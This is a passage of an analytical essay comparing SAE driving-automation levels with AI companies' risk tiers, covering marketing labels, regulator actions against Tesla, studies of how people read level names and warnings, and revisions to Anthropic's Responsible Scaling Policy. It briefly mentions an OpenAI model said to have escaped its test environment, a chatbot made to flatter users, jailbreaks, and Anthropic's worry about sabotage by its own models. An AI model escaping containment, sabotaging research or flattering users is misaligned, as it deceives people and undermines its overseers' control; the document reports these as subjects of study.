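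The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature can steer, brake and accelerate at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive again when the system signals. At Level 4 the person can fall asleep, because the system will bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only under conditions that the manufacturer specifies, such as motorways, low speeds or good weather. SAE calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can affect how hard a feature is to engineer more than its level does. Driverless shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed airport tracks for decades, and SAE points out that a Level 3 feature on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

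SAE's 2021 text contains several rules that, if followed, would prevent people from reading the levels as a status ranking. Levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The level is based on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it on the road. This is reasonable for engineers, who need to know what they are testing, but it lets a company truthfully announce a Level 4 system years before anyone can ride in it unsupervised.

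Driving automation levels apply to features, not to whole vehicles, so "a Level 3 car" is imprecise, much like "an ASL-3 model". SAE recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system, but advertisers have not adopted the term.

SAE also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". In Stevens's terms they are more than nominal, because swapping Levels 1 and 4 would lose the order in which the system takes over the driver's tasks. SAE itself refers to "upper" and "lower" levels, and to a feature being "demoted" from Level 5 to Level 4. It is easier to defend SAE's explanation that the numbers imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or date of arrival, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

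The last rule forbids fractional levels, and SAE gives 2.5 and 4.7 as examples. SAE also rules out calling a very capable Level 3 feature a "partial" Level 4. The person either has to stand by to take over or doesn't, so a decimal would blur who is responsible for what.

### From Level 5 down to Level 2++

Carmakers treated the driving automation levels as a ranking. In 2016 Ford promised a Level 4 car for ride-hailing services by 2021. Audi presented its A8 in 2017 as the first production car built for Level 3, but in 2020 it dropped its plan to activate the feature. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in July 2020 that his company was very close to Level 5 and would complete the basic functions for it that year. Honda leased the first approved Level 3 cars to customers in Japan in 2021.

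Companies' ambitions moved down the scale. People in the industry sometimes describe a race to Level 5, then to Level 4, then to Level 3, although the dates overlap too much for the races to have happened strictly in that order. In the clearest case, Ford stopped backing its Level 4 developer, Argo AI, in 2022 and moved the money to Level 3 and what it called Level 2+.

Mercedes-Benz dropped the Level 3 system it had on the market and turned to a supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it has described as "Level 2++". The Autopian's *PSA*, an angry column on a motoring site, argues that the pluses confuse how sophisticated the software is with whether a human has to supervise it. Drivers of the Mercedes system have to watch the road at all times, as they would with a plainer Level 2 feature. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes is bringing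 the system to the United States, starting with an early-access programme in some Californian cities in December.

Mercedes moved from a Level 3 feature on SAE's scale, which let drivers look away from the road, to a Level 2 feature, which doesn't. The pluses added to "Level 2" make the change sound less like a retreat and suggest that the system is nearly at Level 3, though the driver must still watch the road.

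Like BSL-3+, the unofficial grade "L2+" has a practical origin. Two readers explained it in comments on the Autopian column. One had heard engineers use "L2+" for supervised systems that allow hands-free driving. The other wrote that the industry had no agreed term for such systems, that the first ones worked only on certain stretches of road, and that companies added a second plus when their systems began to work elsewhere. Reader comments are weak evidence, but the distinction they describe is real and useful to buyers, and SAE's levels don't capture it.

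Of all the labels on either scale, decimal driving levels are the strongest sign of a status reading, because it's hard to see what else the decimals could be for. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026), from a Chinese car-industry news service, describes years of competition over navigation-guided driver assistance in which companies tried to claim "the most advanced definition", including "L2.5" and "L2.9". A plus can at least stand for a function, such as hands-free driving. A buyer can learn from "L2.9" only that the system is better than a rival's L2.5 and close to L3. The decimals also treat the levels as an interval scale, when a driver either has to watch the road or doesn't.

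### The dispute over defining Level 2+

SAE tried to end the use of in-between levels. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* names Barbara Wendling as chair of the committee responsible for the standard. In 2021 she told the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering that there was no such thing as Level 2-Plus, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" Mercedes still adopted the label "Level 2++". The standard is voluntary, and SAE cannot punish anyone for misusing it.

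Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that somebody should define "Level 2+" because companies use it anyway. King's College London makes much the same case for BSL-3+. As long as "Level 2+" has no definition, each company can give it whatever meaning suits its product, and no regulator can call that use false. A definition could require, for example, that a car with a Level 2+ feature monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

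Koopman's proposal for an official Level 2+ would give companies one more level to compete for, and they could then start claiming "Level 2+ Plus". It might also weaken the scale's most important message, that everyone using a Level 2 system has to watch the road. Wendling's position protects that message, but only among people who already respect the standard.

Wendling also conceded, in the same interview, that the scale is a convention and "could be other than it is", so a further category is logically possible. SAE already asks manufacturers to state a feature's operating conditions alongside its level, and it could ask them to state separately whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. That would give buyers the information that "2+" is supposed to convey without adding another number to rank. SAE may be able to make this change in a revision, since the edition that SAE International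 shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is listed as "to be revised".

In a letter to SAE on 17 March 2022, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members build nearly 99 per cent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, complained of "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. It was most concerned about whether people understood the driver's responsibility. The Alliance praised a new SAE graphic that separated "driver support" from "automated driving", and asked for more material like it or for changes to the standard.

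The letter is good evidence that the industry knew of the problem, though the Alliance didn't say how many people were confused or how it found out. The Alliance offered to support SAE's work, but it asked nothing of the carmakers' own advertising departments and didn't mention plus signs or suggest that its members stop using them.

### Official action against misleading names

Regulators have objected to product names more than to levels. The best-documented case is Tesla, which sold Level 2 features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Neither name is an SAE level, and SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it to mean too many different things. Such names can still act as unofficial grades by suggesting a level the feature doesn't have.

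In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over advertising that began in May 2021 and said the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and broke state law. The department adopted that conclusion on 16 December (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

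The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days. The department instead put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before any suspension of sales. Tesla complied by dropping the Autopilot product across the United States in January 2026, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that neither licence would be suspended. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

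Tesla still disputes the finding and has sued the department in Los Angeles Superior Court. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company complains that it was unfairly portrayed as a fraud. Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, reports that Tesla wants the court to cancel the whole order. The suit appears to be still pending.

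Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in October 2026 and now sells the system there as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible for the car. Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) describes the change as part of a deal in which Tesla offered the new name and agreed to limit how far the system may exceed the speed limit, and Germany will support its approval across the European Union. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) also links the new name to Tesla's wish for approval.

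Tesla kept the rest of its sales pitch. According to Lambert, the new German web page is a translation of the American one with a different product name, and it still ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous". In the United States, Tesla still charges $99 a month for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla changed each name where a regulator could withhold a sales licence, in California, or an approval, in Europe. This is fair evidence that pressure changed the wording, but not that Tesla came to think the old names were misleading, and the lawsuit suggests that it didn't.

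China has dealt more directly with how the levels are advertised. In April 2025 a research centre of the Ministry of Public Security warned that passing off a Level 2 system as "autonomous driving" could count as false advertising. *智驾宣传迎最严红线* (星辰失控者, 2026), a self-published commentary on the portal Sina, puts the possible fine at five to ten times the cost of the advertising, with up to two years in prison if the deception leads to deaths or other serious harm. It lists "L2.9" and "quasi-L3" among the terms that had led buyers to expect a car that drives itself.

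On 10 October 2026, China's industry ministry and three other authorities published a draft notice on carmakers' marketing, which is still under consultation. 凤凰网's *四部门：汽车生产企业不得作虚假、夸大或引人误解的宣传* (2026) reports that the notice would ban false, exaggerated or misleading promotion and any advertising that encourages drivers to neglect their responsibility. Companies would also have to describe a feature's limits truthfully. On 15 October, the authorities summoned more than 30 carmakers and gave them similar instructions, according to Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing* (2026).

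That meeting followed an investigation into broken brake-pedal brackets, and both the meeting and the draft cover new vehicle designs in general, so driver assistance is only one of many cases they address. The mandatory national standard GB 47955 deals specifically with navigation-guided assistance. Gasgoo expects it to end the contest over definitions because companies will no longer be able to make unverified claims. If Gasgoo is right, China will have given the definitions legal force, which SAE could not do.

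None of these actions shows how the names affected the people who read them. A regulator can find a name misleading without measuring how many buyers it misled or whether they drove differently afterwards. Tesla customers had a related problem when they tried to sue as a group in California. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out the order allowing them to do so on 16 October 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because the customers had no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that they have asked the full court to reconsider.

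The court's objection was that different buyers had seen different things. It did not find that the statement was true or that nobody believed it. The same variation among buyers makes it hard to work out a name's effect from sales and court records. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing everyone in an experiment the same name and then asking what they think the car can do.

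## Experiments and surveys on how people read level names and danger ratings

Researchers who have run such experiments have mostly studied whether people misunderstand the levels, for example by thinking that a Level 2 car can drive itself. Few have measured whether people read a level as a mark of status. Either can happen without the other. For example, a driver may know exactly what Level 3 means and think more highly of a company for selling a Level 3 car.

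### Five names for the same level

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five Level 2 systems then on sale. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the five names, chosen at random, without mentioning any car brand or describing what the systems did (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*).

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 per cent of people asked about Tesla's name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

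The names were assigned at random, so the differences probably come from the names. But Autopilot was already famous, and people may have been recalling news about Tesla even though the interviewers didn't mention the brand. "Safe" was also sometimes the right answer. Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road, but drivers who heard only its name had no way of knowing this.

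A survey by the motoring organisation AAA had a similar headline result but a weaker design. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. The sample was 1,003 drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. AAA's figure covers all three names together, and there is no comparable figure for a plainer name, so nobody can tell how much of the 40 per cent is due to the word "pilot".

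### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, came closer to measuring the effect of a name by using the same car throughout. All 90 participants drove a Cadillac with its logos covered for about 31 miles on a Maryland motorway. Some learned to use a feature called "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The rest learned to use "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and both sets of materials contained the same basic safety facts.

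After the training, 88 of the 90 knew that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group in what the car could do in all eight scenarios where a collision threatened, and in seven of 18 other driving situations. The trainers had told everyone that the system responds only to vehicles ahead. Even after the drive, only 44 per cent of the AutonoDrive group knew that it would not react to cars at the sides, compared with 84 per cent of the DriveAssist group.

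Behaviour on the road differed less. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel for 88 per cent of the sampled time, and the DriveAssist group for 77 per cent. When the car unexpectedly handed back control, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how quickly they took the wheel.

Singer and Jenness acknowledge that they cannot isolate the name's effect, because they changed so much else with it. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with his hands behind his head, and the researcher who demonstrated AutonoDrive was more exuberant. They tested a whole style of marketing, so the result is weaker evidence about names but a better model of how people usually encounter an AI tier, in an announcement full of other claims.

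The experiment also provides a little evidence about admiration. The AutonoDrive group believed the car could do more, but after driving, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they rated the system's performance, comfort or fun. But both groups had just driven the same car, and nobody asked them whether the feature made its manufacturer look more advanced than other carmakers.

Experience didn't reliably correct people's mistakes. Before the drive, 27 per cent of the DriveAssist group wrongly thought the system would probably or definitely slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards 62 per cent thought so, probably because the drive had gone well and had never tested the belief. People who read that a model is High in biology are in a similar position, since hardly any of them will ever see the dangerous ability in use.

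### Whether drivers understand the levels

In July 2018, Bobbie Seppelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Consumer Reports surveyed 292 people about what drivers still have to do when a car is partly or fully automated. *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation* describes the survey. SAE's level names and definitions were shown to 111 participants, and the other 181 saw simpler ones written by the researchers. For each of six kinds of automation, participants ticked which of four tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, watching the road, and responding in an emergency.

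The average score was 2.77 out of 4. Guessing at random would average 2, so people did only moderately well with the definition in front of them. They understood the lowest and highest levels best. The simpler wording improved understanding of some levels and reduced it for others. The researchers suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding".

People who misread a level sometimes underestimated the technology. On "Conditional Self-Driving", the researchers' own term for something like Level 4, the average was only 1.62. The term is defined as technology that does all the driving under certain conditions, so people who answered wrongly gave the driver too much to do.

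The respondents averaged about 62 years old and came through websites connected with MIT, so they don't represent car buyers in general. The questions also left out the level numbers, describing "Partial Driving Automation" without calling it Level 2, so the scores don't show whether people think a 3 is better than a 2.

The market-research firm J.D. Power produced a more widely reported result with partners including MIT. Streetsblog (2021) reported experts' worry that drivers might believe assistance systems prevent crashes as well as fully autonomous ones would. A year later, *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (Hope, 2022) reported that consumers' understanding of the technology was still low and might be falling.

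Philip Koopman objected that the 2021 survey had asked "a nonsense question". In Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, he explains that respondents chose among seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle", and that the researchers marked answers matching Levels 4 and 5 as correct. The question used a term that SAE advises against. It also went against the standard's warning not to call a Level 4 feature "fully automated", so under the standard the Level 4 answer was wrong.

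Koopman is right about the marking, and his point undermines any claim about what share of drivers failed a test of the SAE levels. The answers still show what people take "self-driving" to mean, which matters because companies advertise with that word. Koopman doesn't think the public understands the levels. He calls them "hopeless for general public education" and reports that journalists, regulators and even technologists get them wrong.

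*A Taxonomic Odyssey*, by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), cites earlier research which found that 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when nobody in Europe could buy even a Level 3 system. The same caution applies here, because how alarming this is depends on what those consumers meant by "self-driving".

Kim and colleagues also cite critics who think the scale implies that more automation is inherently better. Those critics were giving their own interpretation of the scale and had not tested how readers understand it. Kim and colleagues then held a workshop with seven experts, some of whom worked out how buyers might use the levels, for example to ask for a car with Level 2 automation. This is a reasonable guess, but the workshop did not survey buyers.

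### Whether danger labels attract people

Age limits and violence warnings are closer to AI risk tiers than driving levels are, because they are meant to warn of danger. Psychologists have tested for a "forbidden fruit effect", in which these labels make a film or game more appealing.

Such an effect could have several causes. People may resent a limit on their freedom and want the forbidden thing more, a response called reactance. They may value something because it is hard to get. Or they may simply learn from the label that the product contains what they were looking for, an explanation that Decock and Van Looy (2011) call "promising fruit" in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*.

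One early experiment used a message similar to "too dangerous to release". A researcher gave 65 students in Britain a list of nine rock albums and told some of them that one album was the only one in the country declared legally obscene. Those students ranked it as more attractive than the other students did.

Later studies used ordinary ratings. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues had 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 read descriptions of invented video games with different labels. Children of all ages were keener on games with restrictive age labels, according to HealthDay. Fox News quotes her co-author Elly Konijn as saying that the more restrictive the label, the more attractive the game. A 2003 meta-analysis had found an average effect of 0.25 for males and practically none (0.003) for females.

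Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, suspected that these results came from the materials used in the experiments. Most experimenters had described each film or game in a paragraph or less and made the label conspicuous, in some cases with bold capitals and asterisks. They instead showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs and games, with the official symbols in their normal size and place.

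Age symbols made almost no difference to how attractive pupils found the products. On a ten-point scale, products with no age symbol averaged 6.00, products the pupil was old enough for 6.02, and products the pupil was too young for 6.01. With a sample this large, the study would very probably have detected an effect of the size found in earlier research. Among the 9- to 11-year-olds, warnings of violence, sex and bad language lowered the average from 6.45 to 6.12.

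Gosselt and colleagues list nine earlier experiments. Five found a forbidden fruit effect, two found it only for boys or for one rating system, and two found none. One of the two that found none was also the only experiment to use realistic materials, and in it the label made music albums less attractive. This is fairly strong evidence that labels attract people mainly when they know little else about the product, although some of the Dutch pupils may not have noticed the symbols.

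Decock and Van Looy also used realistic covers, for games they had made up, and asked 41 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of them. Participants aged 12 to 17 did choose covers with a warning label more often than covers without one, but the labels made no difference to adults. The researchers concluded that minors were attracted by the restriction itself, since a label that merely advertised exciting content should have attracted adults as well. With only about 20 people in each age group, the study is weak evidence for either explanation.

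Very little of this research applies directly to AI tiers. Most participants were children or students choosing entertainment, whereas AI companies' most important customers are adults and businesses. A violence warning also doesn't indicate how well a game is made, while a High rating in cybersecurity indicates an ability that some customers would pay for. If tiers do attract buyers, the likelier reason is that the rating signals something they want ("promising fruit"), not that they resist being warned off (reactance). A buyer who sees the tier as evidence that a model is good at finding security flaws isn't necessarily treating it as a status ranking, because that information would be just as useful if a rival's model had the same rating.

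The studies are more relevant to a model that a company announces and then withholds. Critics who accuse AI companies of marketing through fear assume something like a forbidden fruit effect. In the laboratory, one appeared when people saw a conspicuous warning, had little other information and couldn't get the product, and all three conditions are present here. But nobody has shown that adults respond to such an announcement as the students responded to the obscene album.

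### Experiments with AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a real AI tier, such as ASL-3 or High. The closest research is on warnings about chatbots' flaws. These warnings generally lower people's opinion of the product.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) divided 500 participants into five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer, and the others worked through cards explaining the risks of asking a language model for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and health-specific cards lowered it further. The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

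In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were in the conflict.

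Trust in a single answer and trust in AI generally can also change independently. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants who received warnings during their chats came to see the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a warning on one answer could make answers without warnings look more reliable. Tiers might have a similar side effect if people assume that a model without a tier is safe.

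All these warnings indicate that a product is worse than people might think, whereas a risk tier indicates that a model is more powerful and so could easily improve its reputation. Zhou and colleagues cite other studies in which trustworthiness labels made people more willing to use AI, and certificates raised trust before use while making people less vigilant. A tier that comes with strong safeguards might work like a certificate. Researchers can therefore find support for predicting that a tier will either harm or improve a model's reputation.

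Experiments on autonomy levels have a different gap. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) took three levels from a published scale and varied whether an AI agent asked for approval before sending messages. It tested how people respond to an agent's behaviour, which may be quite different from how they respond to the name of its level.

Several studies deal with support for regulation, again without tiers:

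- Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether predictions of catastrophe make people care less about present problems. They ran three experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, and concern about present problems remained high.
- Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people for an advocacy foundation and found existential risk the least effective theme for mobilising them.
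- Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that responded well to a case for safety guardrails. It began with jobs and harm to children, and only later reached an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment.
- At a Harvard event about AI and extinction, 89 attendees raised their median estimate of the risk from 50 to 70 per cent, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. They had chosen to attend, and there was no control group.

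These results suggest that talking about danger can increase concern, and that warning about remote dangers is a poor way to mobilise people. They don't measure the added effect of the word "Critical".

There is even less evidence about willingness to pay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. Companies may well react differently from the public. But Amodei has an interest in the claim, and corporate buyers could also have chosen Anthropic's models for their quality.

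Many readers may lack the background to understand level names and danger ratings in their technical sense. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found that they widely recognised failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems that arise from how developers design and release a model, and risk tiers govern decisions about release.

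### An experiment on a real tier

Researchers could test how a tier label affects readers by giving each of three groups a different version of the same model announcement. All three versions would describe the same abilities, including what the model can do in cybersecurity. The first would add that the company had rated the model High, the second would describe the safeguards without naming a tier, and the third would add neither. Any difference between the first and third groups' responses would then come from the label.

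The safeguards need a separate experimental group because information about them can change opinions by itself. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar design in a survey experiment about a hypothetical company whose AI had developed subjective experience. One group was told that the project had safeguards, another was told that it had none, and a third served as a control. Among AI researchers, about 54 per cent of the control group supported the project, compared with 22 per cent of those told that it had no safeguards.

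Participants would then answer questions on which a technical and a status reading lead to different results.

| Question | Expected effect of the label if people read it technically | Expected effect if people read it as status |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the model at cybersecurity? | Little or none, though a formal rating may make the claims more credible | Higher ratings |
| How good is it at unrelated work, such as translation? | None | Higher ratings |
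| How well protected is it? | Higher ratings, because the tier requires safeguards | No clear prediction |
| How does the company compare with its rivals? | None | Higher ratings, but less so if a rival has the same tier |

The researchers should also ask about trust, willingness to pay and support for regulation, but either reading could raise or lower any of these. The question about translation is more useful because a cybersecurity tier gives a technical reader no reason to change their answer to it.

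To test the last row, half of the first group would also learn that a rival's model had reached High, and half of the second group would learn that a rival used the same safeguards. If people read the tier as status, the news about the rival should lower their opinion of the company more in the first group than in the second.

The sample would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.15, they need about 700 per group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues recruited. The comparison involving rivals is a difference between two differences, so it needs twice as many, about 1,400 in each of its four subgroups.

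The tier should appear where a company would normally put it, since the forbidden fruit effect disappeared once Gosselt and colleagues stopped exaggerating the labels. Another group could see an invented rating such as "Band C", just as Decock and Van Looy added a skull-and-crossbones label that no rating board uses. If "Band C" impressed people as much as "High", they would be responding to the look of an official grade rather than to knowledge of OpenAI's scale. The participants should include both members of the public and people who buy AI for companies, because a business that needs a model to find security flaws may read the label differently from someone who has only heard that the model is dangerous.

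## What AI safety frameworks say their tiers mean, compared across versions

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their tier definitions, so anyone who wants to read a tier in its technical sense needs the current one. The companies' policy documents are good evidence of what they wanted the labels to do, and the revisions are also evidence. A company may edit a definition because it has learned more about a risk, or because complying with the old wording was about to become expensive.

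### How the meaning of "ASL" changed

Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around if-then promises. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stricter protections. Anthropic later explained that it described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it couldn't yet tell what models several generations away would need.

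At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a set of safeguards or a model that required them. According to the changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term has referred only to groups of safeguards since October 2024. The company wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of sorting whole models into broad categories, and it didn't mention prestige. But the change also removed the kind of comparison needed to read the levels as a status ranking, since under the old usage an ASL-3 model was officially more dangerous than an ASL-2 model.

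The October 2024 revision also loosened some rules. Anthropic now allowed itself six months between full rounds of tests, up from three. It dropped the requirement for a safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, between its current models and the next threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter protections automatically, but led to further tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Other changes added work. The company created a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, where previously they had run a fixed set of tests.

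Anthropic admitted at the time that it had broken some of the old rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and in one area it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, neither of which would have broken the new rules.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to the threshold in biology and far from the one in AI research, so there is no single next level to define. Anthropic gave up the assumption that dangerous abilities rise together, which is what makes numbered levels look like a ladder. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months before it first applied ASL-3, the change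 also removed its obligation to specify what would come after that level.

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. The standard had excluded only one kind of insider threat, highly sophisticated employees working under the control of a foreign state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from a skilled employee determined to steal them. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. In AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

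This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic could have made most of it in October 2024, when it last revised the standard. The main difference by May was that Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard. The episode also makes ASL numbers harder to compare over time. A company meeting the ASL-3 standard in April 2025 would have had to guard against more people than one meeting it in June, though both could have used the same label.

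### The zone of ambiguity

The original policy depended on knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. After two and a half years, Anthropic reported that this was much harder than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it often couldn't establish whether they had passed them. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

The main example is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions about dangerous organisms is easier than making one. Anthropic supported a large trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

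AI research poses a similar problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, but warned that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its precautions wouldn't depend entirely on a doubtful judgment.

Anthropic has applied stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model needed them, as it did with Claude Opus 4. If a rival waited for proof before doing the same with an equally capable model, Anthropic would appear to be ahead.

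The ambiguity also made the thresholds less useful for persuading governments and competitors to act, which Anthropic had hoped would happen when a model reached one. Anthropic conceded that a company has a weak case for asking everyone else to take precautions if it cannot say for certain whether its own model is dangerous.

### What remains of the ASLs

In 2024, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following the industry recommendations. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that this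 situation "has not yet arisen".

The new policy has no fixed list of protections for future levels. According to an appendix to the July version, Anthropic found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue. It still uses ASLs to distinguish the protections it maintains for existing models. For models that could help people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous abilities, it asks for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model, but it does not call this standard ASL-4.

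Anthropic considered keeping the higher numbers. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to reach, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. A company that mainly wanted prestige from its scale would have liked this option, because it could have easily announced ASL-4 and been the only company to have it. Anthropic's decision to reject it is the best evidence in these documents that the company didn't treat the numbers as status symbols.

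Removing the numbers hasn't made the thresholds easy to define. In version 3.0, a model crossed the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant doubling progress or the researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In the July text's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and triple the efficiency of their algorithms, so the effective scale of their models grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

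In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It had now published three wordings in less than five months, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic also sets itself public goals in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, from February 2026, was to find weaknesses in its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. The goal's title, "World-class internal red-teaming", sounds more like a boast than "ASL-3" does. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself,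 but it published the criterion in advance. It plans another framework, on the pace of AI development, by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Competition that Anthropic wanted

From the start, Anthropic intended its policy to influence competitors. It hoped that announcing the policy would begin a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them to save money.

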